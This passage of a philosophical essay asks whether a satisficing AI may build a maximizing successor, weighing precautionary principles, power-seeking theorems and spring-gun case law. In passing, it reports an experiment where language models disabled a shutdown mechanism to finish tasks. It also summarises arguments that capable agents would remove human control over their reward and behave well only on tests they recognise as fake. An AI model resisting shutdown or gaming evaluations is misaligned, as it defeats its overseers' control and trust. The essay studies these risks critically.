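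Finally, a ground should pass the *new cases* test by settling cases that nobody designed it for. For example, the relief agent might find a maximizer that someone else built and be able to switch it off, or it might train a human volunteer who will stop at nothing to deliver aid. A good ground implies verdicts on such cases without an extra clause for each, and we should be able to accept those verdicts after thinking about them.

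A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggests why new cases matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same prediction about the last toss, but the second person seems much more credible, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Likewise, if someone constructed a ground to condemn the original successor, the fact that it condemns that successor is little reason to think the ground is principled.

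But a rule can settle new cases without explaining anything. Smid mentions the rule that every predicate defines a set, except where this would lead to a contradiction. This rule blocks a whole family of paradoxes and is plainly ad hoc. John Maynard Keynes thought that successful predictions impress us mainly because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it. If he is right, success in new cases is a sign that a ground has independent support, but it can't replace that support. Schindler allows that hypotheses can be more or less ad hoc, so a ground that passes some of these tests is better than none.

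### Can the ban do without a ground?

Defenders of the ban could reply that it is a basic moral truth, with nothing further to explain it. Explanations end somewhere, and perhaps nothing further explains Ross's duties not to kill or lie. Smid's definition allows this reply, because a solution isn't ad hoc when it is unreasonable to demand an explanation for it. A historian of the Pont-Saint-Esprit deaths needn't explain why ergot is poisonous, though a chemist might have to.

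Calling the ban a basic duty, like the duties not to kill or lie, would rescue it, but this reply is hard to defend. Those duties apply throughout human life and are familiar to almost everyone, whereas the ban depends on how a successor makes decisions, a technical matter on which most people have no view. The ban's defenders also hold it because they think maximizers are dangerous, and it would be odd to call a prohibition basic when it rests on a further reason. If they still insist that it is basic, they can give flood victims no reason why the relief agent refuses to build the constrained maximizer and delivers aid worth 60 instead of 90. An opponent could just as easily declare it a basic truth that the agent must build the best successor it can.

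A different reply is that a firm intuition is itself evidence. The method of *reflective equilibrium* relies on this idea. We adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they agree. Peter Singer has suggested rejecting the method entirely, which *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues is unnecessary. But even if we keep it, evidence that an act is wrong doesn't explain why it is wrong. Smid gives the example of rain. Seeing rain justifies my belief that it is raining, but doesn't explain why it rains. Similarly, we might be justified in believing that the relief agent must not build the original successor and still have only an ad hoc rule against it.

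The intuition also supports only part of the ban. Many people may feel sure that the agent must not build something that will seize boats, but it is harder to be sure that the agent must not build the constrained maximizer. Defenders who rely on intuition alone may therefore have to give up part of the ban. They also have to consider other ways to reach equilibrium, such as abandoning the threshold that permitted the successor.

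### Justifying a rule

The most promising reply is that the ban is a rule rather than a basic moral principle. A moral principle is a claim about which acts are wrong, while a rule is something people adopt, teach, enforce and sometimes repeal, and they can justify it by the results of having it. For example, a hospital may forbid nurses to give certain drugs without a second signature. Most unsigned doses would do no harm, and nobody thinks a missing signature is wrong in itself, but the rule may prevent enough mistakes to be worth the delay.

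Smid describes a similar defence in mathematics. Critics complain that the standard axioms of set theory avoid the known paradoxes without explaining them. Penelope Maddy answers that axioms need only be simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, free of contradiction, and don't need an explanation drawn from some earlier idea of what a set is.

If the ban is a rule of this kind, its purpose no longer counts against it, because preventing bad results is a good reason to adopt a rule. It may also forbid some harmless acts, including building the constrained maximizer, if a more precise rule would be too hard to apply. Defenders can answer the charge this way, but the ban then depends on facts about its effects. They have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify the loss of aid, and compare it with other rules, such as one that requires human approval for every successor. They also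 can't conclude that creating a maximizer is wrong in itself, so they still need to explain why an agent should obey the rule when it knows that breaking it would do no harm.

A satisficing theory has a further problem if it applies its own standard to rules. Several sets of rules may have good enough results, some with the ban and some without it. The theory would then permit people to adopt the ban but wouldn't require them to. It could require the ban if no set of rules without it had good enough results, but defenders of the theory would have to show that. Or it could require the best set of rules, but then it would be a maximizing theory about rules, even if the rules let agents settle for less than the best.

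## Can precaution justify the ban?

The usual reason for the ban is that nobody can be sure in advance that a maximizing successor won't cause a disaster. This kind of worry applies far beyond satisficing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which regulators disregarded as a danger because they lacked scientific proof. A *precautionary principle* is meant to prevent such mistakes by calling for action against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. If a sound precautionary principle rules out maximizing successors, the ban has support apart from the wish to block them.

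In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel divides every version of the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. In one of his examples, the harm is irreversible damage, the damage need only be possible, and the precaution is to ban the activity. A milder version requires some scientific evidence of the damage and recommends a substitute for the activity if one is feasible. To justify the ban as a precaution, its defenders have to say what harm maximizers threaten, how likely that harm has to be, and why no weaker measure would be enough.

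### What happens to whatever the measure omits

Suppose the relief agent's successor has ten barrels of fuel for its boats. The town's hospital needs two of them for a pump that keeps the wards dry, but the successor's measure counts only aid delivered. The first eight barrels let it deliver 98 units of aid, and the last two would add 2. Almost anyone in charge would leave two barrels for the pump, but the maximizer burns them because its measure gives the pump no value, so any extra aid outweighs it. It would do the same if the last two barrels added only a hundredth of a unit, or if the hospital had a thousand patients.

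A satisficer with the same measure doesn't value the pump either. But if its threshold is 70, it can reach that with fuel to spare, so some of its acceptable plans leave the pump running, while none of the maximizer's do.

Leaving something out of the measure does no harm if it doesn't compete with what the measure includes. If the pump also kept the aid warehouse dry, the maximizer might well fuel it. A more powerful successor is more dangerous partly because it can find uses for things that nobody thought of as supplies.

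Barrington argues in *Absolutist AI* (2023) that it is extremely hard to list everything we care about, and also hard to train a system to respond to the whole list. An incomplete measure may therefore be difficult to fix by adding what it leaves out. Even a measure as broad as wellbeing may leave out too much. If other beings could turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do, a system that maximizes wellbeing might favor replacing humanity.

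An incomplete measure is worse in an agent that treats it as complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a person who may switch it off. The paper proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. It also cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting their next task would lead to a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. The experiment shows that a system may put its task ahead of an instruction to stop, but it does not show that these models are maximizers.

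### One chance in a hundred

In the flood case, the original successor is worth 100. Let p be the chance that its aim omits something worth 5,000, and suppose that the overall result would then be −5,000. The scale now has to count everything of value, not just aid. The expected value of building is

100(1 − p) − 5,000p = 100 − 5,100p

If p is 1%, this is 49, just below the relief agent's threshold of 50, so the agent must not build. If p is 0.5%, it is 74.5, and the agent may build. The cutoff is just over 0.98%. Building is better than doing the relief work itself, which is worth 60, only if p is below about 0.78%.

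Ordinary expected value therefore supports a conditional rule against building a successor that is too likely to have a dangerous omission. The satisficer's threshold already implies this rule. But the ban is unconditional, and this calculation supports it only when such an omission is likely enough.

The conditional rule is also hard to apply, because a fraction of a percentage point can change the verdict. The relief agent's measure creates another difficulty because it counts only aid. If the agent gives the successor the same measure, the agent's calculation has the same gap, so it will value building at 100 even when the true figure is 49. An agent can't estimate the effect of an omission it doesn't know about. It could make a general allowance for unknown omissions, or follow a rule that doesn't rely on its own estimate. The risk of unknown omissions is a better argument for a flat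 ban than the size of the disaster, because the calculation already includes the size.

Another response is to give bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. *Ambiguity-aversion* applies when we can't assign sharp probabilities, and tells us to decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. *Risk-avoidance* gives worse outcomes more attention than their probabilities alone would justify. One simple way to model risk-avoidance is to square the probability of the good outcome:

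−5,000 + (1 − p)² × 5,100

At p = 0.5%, this is about 49, so the agent refuses a risk it would otherwise have accepted. Risk-avoidance roughly halves the acceptable risk, but it doesn't produce a flat ban, because the agent still builds if p is below about 0.49%.

### Principles strict enough for a flat ban

In 2003, Martin Peterson formulated a stricter principle, under which an agent must reject any act that has a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed limit. If the limit is −1,000, the relief agent must not build, whether p is 1% or one in a billion.

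Taken literally, the precautionary principle rules out far too much. While delivering aid by boat, the relief agent might set off a chain of accidents that burns down the town. Doing nothing might also lead to disaster, because someone the agent could have rescued might have prevented one. Most defenders of precaution exclude far-fetched possibilities, but then the verdict depends on evidence again, and someone who wants to build the successor can argue that the disaster it might cause is far-fetched.

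*Maximin* is a different rule, under which an agent chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is best. For the relief agent, the worst outcome of building is −5,000. If the agent is certain to deliver 60 by doing the work itself, maximin selects that option, however small p is.

As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an act that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first act, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed maximin as a core precautionary principle for cases that meet four conditions:

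- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious act guarantees.
- The acts that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The condition about gains suits a satisficer well. The relief agent has a threshold of 50 and can deliver 60 by itself, so by its own standard it doesn't need the other 40. Satisficing therefore gives it a reason not to gamble for more. This is the closest link between satisficing and precaution, and it makes the ban look less ad hoc.

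But the people still waiting for aid care a great deal about the other 40 units, whatever the agent's threshold is. If the threshold is 70, the agent can't reach it by doing the work itself, so it does care about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply when only the successor can reach the threshold. It also doesn't apply if the agent knows that p is 0.5%, since the first condition fails.

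Steel objects more broadly that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision, in which a precaution that requires little sacrifice prevents a catastrophe. Many rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it in such cases. The conditions therefore give little guidance when precaution requires a large sacrifice.

Maximin also fits poorly with a theory that contains options to do less than the best, because it requires the agent to choose the act with the best worst outcome. If idling guarantees 30 and doing the work guarantees 60, maximin requires the agent to do the work, however much the agent would have to sacrifice. Peterson's principle only rules out dangerous acts and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. It therefore fits better with options, provided that its defenders can say which dangers count.

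### When refusing to build is dangerous too

Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it rules out every course of action. As he formulates it, the principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation carries risks of its own, so the principle also forbids regulating.

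Suppose a dam above the flooded town may burst, and only a maximizing successor could evacuate everyone in time. If the burst has a value of −6,000, that is now the worst outcome of not building the successor, while the worst outcome of building it is still −5,000. Maximin therefore requires the relief agent to build the successor that maximin previously forbade. Peterson's principle fares worse, because it rules out both acts.

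AI developers face a version of this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Precaution doesn't settle the question until someone compares the two dangers.

One reply to Sunstein is that hardly anyone defends the principle he attacks. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Per Sandin suggests instead that each use of the principle concerns one kind of danger. For example, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, not against resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this suggestion because it gives no reason to ignore resistance when deciding how surgeons should prescribe.

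Steel's own answer is to require precautions to pass two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

The simplest version of the ban fails the consistency test. If possible irreversible harm is enough to forbid building, it is also enough to forbid refusing to build, because people cut off by the flood may die without the extra aid. Defenders can raise the harm condition so that only losses above 1,000 count. This makes the ban consistent in the original flood case, but not in the case where the dam may burst.

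The efficiency test is harder to pass, because the ban reduces aid by 40 units. The relief agent could ask an engineer to inspect the successor's aim, give the townspeople a way to switch it off, or build a successor that runs for only a day. Defenders of the ban have to show that such measures wouldn't prevent the disaster, or would reduce aid even more.

### Forbidding capable planners

The argument that less drastic measures wouldn't work is central to the best-known proposal of this kind for AI. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for its results. If an advanced system's objective is to maximize its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from control if it can. Cohen and colleagues argue that the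 same incentive arises for *long-term planning agents* more generally.

Testing, the natural safeguard, may not help. Cohen and colleagues explain why in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers may have to give it a chance to do so. A real chance makes the test dangerous, but a capable system may notice a fake one and behave well, in which case the test reveals little. They therefore propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

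If the argument about testing is right, the proposal meets Gardiner's condition about unreliable probabilities better than the flood case does, because we stipulated p there. But the proposal covers different systems from the ban. It permits weak maximizers, and perhaps a powerful one that plans only a few days ahead. The relief agent's successor might be allowed if its work ended when the water went down. Yet the proposal could forbid a capable satisficer that makes long-term plans. Controls on resources also apply to people who supply a developer but build nothing themselves.

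Later proposals draw the line in different places. The Centre for Future Generations, in recommendations for an international AI safety summit, calls for a prohibition on long-term planning agents "until proven safe". Like the Wingspread Statement, a 1998 formulation of precaution, this puts the burden of proof on developers. The prohibition is temporary in principle, but if tests can't establish safety, it will be permanent in practice unless developers find another kind of proof. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

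Bengio, one of Cohen's co-authors, also co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which connects severe risks more broadly with autonomous agents. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one contributor described the danger as a matter of degree, increasing when developers train a system on outcomes, when those outcomes lie further in the future, and when more of the world lies between the system and its results. If that is right, no sharp boundary separates dangerous agents from safe ones, and a ban has to draw one somewhere for convenience.

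### Waiting instead

A precaution can also delay a risky act without forbidding it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues companies need to slow down. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers build a system, and that the right choices can make it very small.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes a range of cases. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes", and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future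 ones.

Waiting is most useful when a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974. Suppose an engineer needs a day to inspect the relief agent's design, and the delay reduces the value of any later relief effort by 10. If the inspection always reveals an omission, the agent builds a sound successor for 90 or, if the design is flawed, does the work itself for 50. With p at 1%, the expected value is

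0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 50 = 89.6

This is far better than building at once (49) or never building (60). But if the inspection reveals nothing and the agent builds anyway, the expected value falls to 39.1, which is worse than building at once. Cohen and colleagues' doubts about testing therefore count against waiting as well as against building. A developer could still use the time to improve security or training methods.

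Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. They estimate that a general waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland prefers pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. Without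 that explanation, it is hard to tell how long a delay would have to be.

### Do only maximizers seek power?

Precaution supports banning maximizers in particular only if they are more dangerous than other successors. Many researchers fear that AI agents will seek power because resources and influence are useful for almost any goal. Alexander Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power as well.

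Suppose an agent can stay where it is, which leads to outcome A, or take control of a harbour, from which it can reach B, C or D. We don't know what it values, so each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. A maximizer takes the harbour in three cases out of four.

Now suppose that two of the four outcomes are good enough for a satisficer, which picks one of those two at random. Half of the possible pairs include A, and in those cases the agent takes the harbour half of the time. In the other pairs, both outcomes lie beyond the harbour, so the agent always takes the harbour. Overall, the satisficer also takes the harbour three-quarters of the time.

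Turner attributes this to both agents being *retargetable*, meaning that changing what they value changes their choices. Since more outcomes lie beyond the harbour, most possible goals lead the agents there. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that retargetability is enough to produce such tendencies in many models of decision-making, including some that are far from optimal.

But the result for satisficers depends on how they choose among acceptable plans. A satisficer that stays put whenever A is good enough takes the harbour in half of the cases. If three of the four outcomes are good enough, it takes the harbour in a quarter of cases, while the maximizer does so in three-quarters. A satisficer can therefore be safer than a maximizer, but having a threshold isn't enough to make it safer.

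Other philosophers doubt how much these results predict. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad doubts that the results support claims that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that we often can't rank an agent's choices by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the idea is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so his results don't show whether satisficers are safer. They do suggest that precautions should depend on what a successor could control, as well as on its rule of choice.

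The variants of the flood case confirm that a maximizer need not be riskier than a non-maximizer. Suppose the constrained maximizer and the unconstrained satisficer each have a 0.5% chance of a result worth −5,000. The constrained maximizer is otherwise worth 90, so its expected value is about 64.6, and the conditional rule permits the relief agent to build it. The unconstrained satisficer is otherwise worth 70, so its expected value is about 44.7, and the rule forbids building it. The ban would instead forbid the constrained maximizer and permit the unconstrained satisficer.

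A stricter principle could still forbid the constrained maximizer with good reason, because the maximizer's constraints may have gaps, just as its measure does. Barrington recommends absolute constraints as a safeguard against the worst results of a faulty aim, but he warns that a system may find loopholes in a badly worded one. So precaution can explain why a maximizer that takes nobody's boat might still be too dangerous to build.

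Publishing the design can be riskier than building one successor. If ten groups use it and each has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%. The precautionary argument applies to that risk no matter who builds the successors, but it doesn't determine who would be responsible for the harm.

### Imposing a risk

Precaution also seems to conflict with options. A theory with options may let an agent stay at home while a stranger suffers a harm the agent could have prevented. It would be odd if the same theory required the agent to give up 40 units of aid to avoid a 1% chance of harm. If a small chance of harm matters that much, a certain harm should matter more.

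The best reply is that imposing a risk differs from failing to reduce one. You may have no duty to buy your neighbour a smoke alarm, but you do have a duty not to store petrol against their wall. Similarly, the relief agent may be free to leave some flood victims without help, yet not free to expose the town to a new danger. On this view, precaution constrains what the agent does to others, and the agent keeps its option to idle because idling creates no new danger.

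Steel rejects a similar reply, which defends environmental regulation by distinguishing between imposing a risk and failing to reduce one. A government that restricts a chemical causes any harm that results from the restriction, while its reason for acting is a duty to protect people, so the distinction counts against the regulation. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that declines to build a maximizing successor, but it does apply to a state that forbids others to build one. The distinction therefore supports the ban more strongly as a rule for the agent's own conduct than as a law.

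A defender of this reply also has to say how much risk an agent may impose. Forbidding any chance of killing someone would rule out driving to the supermarket, but forbidding only certain killing would let agents take terrible chances with other people's lives. Barrington proposes that an agent work out how badly an act is expected to violate its duties, round the result, and treat the act as violating no duty if the result is zero. Suppose the successor might kill 100 people, and the agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest whole number. If the chance of those deaths is 1%, the expected number is 1, so the constraint counts against building. If the chance is 0.4%, the expected number is 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the agent may build.

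An agent could get around the constraint by dividing one large risk into many small ones. Three successors with a 0.4% risk each would bring the expected number of deaths to 1.2, even though each risk rounds to zero. Barrington therefore suggests the rounding should take into account risks the agent has already run. Even with this correction, the constraint permits some maximizers.

Simon Caney's argument about climate change comes closer to a flat prohibition. Caney holds that if one course of action might plausibly violate people's rights and another would not, we must choose the safe course, however unlikely the violation is. He adds that the people who benefit from risking a climate catastrophe are mostly not the people who would suffer from it. In the flood case, his argument forbids building the successor if it would endanger people downstream to provide extra aid upstream, provided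 that nobody upstream has a right to that aid. If they do, refusing to build would violate that right, so neither course is safe. If the only people in danger are the flood victims, and they ask for the successor knowing the risk, the agent does not impose the danger on anyone against their will, even though it would be building the same maximizer.

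## May an agent build something to do what it may not do itself?

In the flood case, we can object to the maximizing successor without estimating the risk that it causes a disaster, because it will seize private boats, which the relief agent may not do. It would be strange if the agent could escape this constraint by building something to do the seizing. *Non-delegation* is the principle that a constraint on what an agent may do also limits what the agent may build to act for it.

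Some prohibitions allow delegation. A judge may not try her own brother, but she may pass the case to a colleague, and someone without a pilot's licence may hire a pilot. These rules only settle who should do the job. A constraint against theft, however, protects the owner, who loses the same boat whether the relief agent or its successor takes it. Non-delegation is plausible for constraints that protect people from a kind of treatment, whoever it comes from.

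### Guns that fire by themselves

Courts have faced a version of this question since landowners began setting spring guns. A *spring gun* is a loaded gun with a wire attached to its trigger, so that an intruder fires it by stepping on the wire or opening a door. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), an English court denied damages to a man who had accidentally stepped on a spring gun's wire in a landowner's woods, because he had known about the guns when he went in. Yet the judges admitted that the owner would have had no right to shoot the man in person, even if he had announced that he would. In their view, then, a landowner could set a machine to do what he couldn't do by hand. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) describes the outcry that followed. In 1827, Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns against trespassers, except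 in a house at night.

A Connecticut court took the opposite view of what a device may be used to do. In *State v. Moore* (1863), the state prosecuted a man for placing spring guns in his shop, close to a public road. Judge Butler wrote that a man may not do indirectly what he may not do directly. If a thief's offence is too slight to justify shooting him, it doesn't justify setting a gun that he triggers himself. But the shopkeeper won. Connecticut law treated breaking into a shop at night to steal as burglary, and it let owners kill to prevent a burglary, so they could also set guns to do so. The jury also hadn't found that the shot would reach the road with enough force to hurt anyone. Under Butler's rule, an owner may use a device to do whatever he could rightly do in person, and nothing more.

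The best-known spring gun case comes from Iowa. Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse that had stood empty for years. Intruders kept breaking in, even after she and her husband Edward boarded up the windows and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 the couple fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when someone opened the bedroom door. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the gun to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun. A month later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars that he considered antiques. The gun blew away much of his lower right leg, and he spent 40 days in hospital.

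Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), but didn't decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys hadn't raised that point at trial. Chief Justice Moore's opinion quotes a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that a landowner can't use a mechanical device to do what he couldn't do in person, even if he posts a notice. Moore also quotes an earlier U.S. Supreme Court opinion, which describes a spring gun injury as "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it."

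### If the device could tell people apart

The rule could rest on what devices can't do or on what their owners have no right to do. Bohlen and Burns emphasize what devices can't do. A person guarding property must usually warn an intruder before using force, use no more force than the intrusion calls for, and distinguish a burglar from a lawful visitor. A spring gun can do none of these things. In a 1923 Virginia case, a spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the door of a shop.

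This is why the law can be stricter with a machine than with a human guard. If a guard reasonably but mistakenly takes a harmless intruder for a burglar and shoots him, the owner isn't liable. But a South Carolina court held in 1921 that an owner is liable if a spring gun shoots the intruder in the same circumstances. Bohlen and Burns defend the difference on the ground that a person on the spot, unlike a spring gun, may realize at the last moment that the intruder is harmless.

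Bohlen and Burns also doubt that the common law contains a general rule against doing indirectly what one may not do directly. A barbed wire fence may cut a harmless walker whom the landowner would have no right to cut. Courts still permit such fences because the injury is slight, people expect to meet barbed wire, and no landowner can patrol a whole boundary. Bohlen and Burns think this is right. So even in law, a device may do a little more than its owner may do in person, if there is no other practical way to protect the property.

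Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, connects the Katko case with security robots. If such a robot could warn people, judge how much force is necessary and recognize a policeman, most of Bohlen and Burns's complaint would disappear, since a good robot might make fewer mistakes than a tired guard at night. But the Brineys would still have been in the wrong. Katko was a thief, so a gun that could identify thieves perfectly would have shot him too, and nobody has a right to maim a man over some fruit jars. Bohlen and Burns accept this, since they hold that no advance warning can give an owner the right to shoot someone merely to protect property.

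The rule would even be stricter in one respect for a robot that can tell a lost child from a burglar. The owner of a barbed wire fence has an excuse if it hurts the child, because a fence can't tell them apart, but the robot's owner would not have that excuse.

The relief agent's successor is a device of this discerning kind, because it can tell whose boats it is taking. The owner's side of the rule still forbids it, because its maker has no right to take the boats either.

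### A moat, a cliff and a satellite

Lawrence Alexander's *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) gives the most forceful argument that people may set up harms they would have no right to inflict as punishment. It begins with ordinary precautions. A burglar phones a man to say that he is coming for the valuables, but that he has a bad heart and a long search might kill him. The man hides the valuables on a high shelf and comes home to find the burglar dead. In another case, a thief who can't swim tells a castle's owner to drain the moat. Other owners put up an electric fence or hide their jewels on an unscalable cliff. Alexander expects most readers to agree that none of these owners has to make the crime safer for the criminal.

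He then imagines a satellite that can detect every crime and read the offender's state of mind. If the offender knew that the act was a crime and had no excuse or justification, the satellite kills him with a ray, even if the crime was deliberately overstaying a parking space. Everyone knows what the satellite does, and nobody can stop it once it detects a crime. Alexander thinks this Doomsday Machine has the same structure as the moat, because in both cases a person bent on violating someone's rights knowingly takes a deadly risk.

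Alexander sets two conditions for a device of this kind. The person it threatens must have no right to do what sets it off (the *wrongful act* condition), and there must be adequate warning (the *notice* condition). If a device meets both, the harm needn't be in proportion to the offence. Alexander accepts that if five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn, the sheriff may mount a machine gun on the roof, tell them that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave.

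Alexander argues that respecting people's autonomy includes letting them gamble. A competent adult may gamble away what he deserves, so if society makes crime a bad but fair bet, a criminal who takes the bet and loses has no complaint. Alexander then asks how the satellite differs from a judge who orders hanging for pickpockets. He rules out the pickpockets' chance of escape, because a satellite that caught only one offender in three would seem no worse. He also rules out the delay before the punishment, because a moat stocked with snakes whose venom took a year to kill would seem no different from one with crocodiles. The remaining difference is that a judge still has a choice after the crime, while nobody controls the satellite. Alexander doesn't decide whether this matters. If it does, he writes, there is an incentive to leave such punishments to machines. Leaving them to machines for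 that reason is the kind of delegation that non-delegation forbids.

The bet is the weak point of the argument. Bohlen and Burns had already denied that a trespasser who knows about a spring gun consents to being shot, because he hopes to avoid the wire, much as someone facing an armed landowner hopes the landowner will relent. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, also finds it far from obvious how warning people that we will harm them helps to justify harming them. Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes, objects that if I warn you that I will assault you for saying anything I believe to be false, my warning does nothing to justify the assault. Alexander replies that this example doesn't meet his condition that the act be wrongful, because you have a right to speak.

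This answer protects the boat owners too. Suppose the successor announces at noon that it will seize every boat still moored at one o'clock. The owners have had notice, but they have a right to leave their boats where they are, so Alexander's argument, even if sound, can't justify taking the boats. Perhaps an owner who refuses to lend a boat when lives are at stake acts wrongly and loses the protection of the constraint. In that case the relief agent could itself seize the boat and wouldn't need to delegate.

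### Running the argument backwards

Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, uses imaginary machines for a less extreme purpose, to explain why a state may punish criminals at all. Quinn derives a right to threaten potential attackers from people's right to protect themselves. Suppose we could protect ourselves with automatic devices that identify and punish anyone who breaks the law, with no further decision from us. Quinn thinks we would be justified in setting them up, and that doing so is morally equivalent to setting up courts and prisons that carry out the same threats. Quinn concludes that we may also punish people ourselves.

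The main step in Quinn's argument is that if we may build a device to punish someone in a certain way, we may punish them in that way ourselves. This is logically equivalent to saying that if we may not punish someone in a certain way, we may not build a device to do it. Quinn's argument therefore relies on non-delegation, at least for punishment. It looks like an argument against the principle only because Quinn starts from the premise that we may build the devices and concludes that we may punish. The Iowa court instead started from the premise that the Brineys couldn't shoot a thief to protect an empty house and concluded that they couldn't set a gun to do it.

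Much of Alexander's argument can also run in reverse. He moves, with some caution, from the automatic machine gun to a sheriff who fires it, and then to a town council that makes death the penalty for trespassing. Most people are more certain that no council may impose this penalty than they are about the gun on the roof. If the steps between the two cases are sound, the sheriff may not set up the gun.

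The real opponents of non-delegation deny the conditional, and some of Alexander's critics are among them. David Boonin, who thinks that legal punishment can't be justified, uses Alexander's reasoning to object to the theory that punishment is a form of self-defence. If I may protect my roses with a moat full of sharks, then on that theory the state may apparently execute people for stealing roses. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, replies that the two cases differ. A moat is easy to avoid, and its owner faces no later choice about whether to harm anyone. An owner who may dig the moat still may not push a thief into it, because death is out of proportion to the loss of some roses. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, makes a related objection to both Alexander and Quinn. An automatic device needs only one decision, made before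 anyone has done wrong, when the harm may still be prevented. Arguing from the device to a person who inflicts the harm afterwards assumes away the hard question of what could justify a separate act of violence once the threat has failed.

If Cogley is right, an owner may build something that kills thieves although he may not kill them himself. But a moat differs from a push because it stays where it is and the thief has to swim into it. A robot that patrols the bank and throws thieves in would match the push, and it is hard to believe that an owner may build that robot if he may not push thieves in himself.

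Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, explains the difference by asking who acted last. If a thief falls while climbing to my ninth-floor balcony to steal a flowerpot, he has caused his own death, because his was the last voluntary act before it. The same is true of the thieves in Alexander's examples. When I stab someone who is trying to punch me, the last voluntary act is mine, so I need a justification for the harm. Nino treats the satellite like the moat, presumably because it makes no voluntary choices. A successor acts on its own aims and decides which boats to take, so it is less like a moat than the satellite is. And on any view, an owner whose boat stays at its mooring hasn't caused its loss.

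### Foreseen and intended harm

Cogley reports that Quinn and Boonin also agree that people who deploy automatic devices foresee the harm the devices do but don't intend it. A similar question divided the Iowa court in Katko's case, where Justice Larson dissented partly because the jury had never properly considered whether the Brineys intended to shoot an intruder or, as they said, only to scare one away. The relief agent could likewise say that it builds the successor to deliver aid and merely foresees that some people will lose their boats.

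That excuse fits a deterrent better than it fits the successor. If Quinn's devices work perfectly, everyone obeys the law and the devices never punish anybody, so their makers don't need the harm to happen. The relief agent does need its successor to seize boats. A maximizer that respected its maker's constraints would deliver 90 units and the original successor delivers 100, but the agent can gain the extra 10 only if the successor takes boats.

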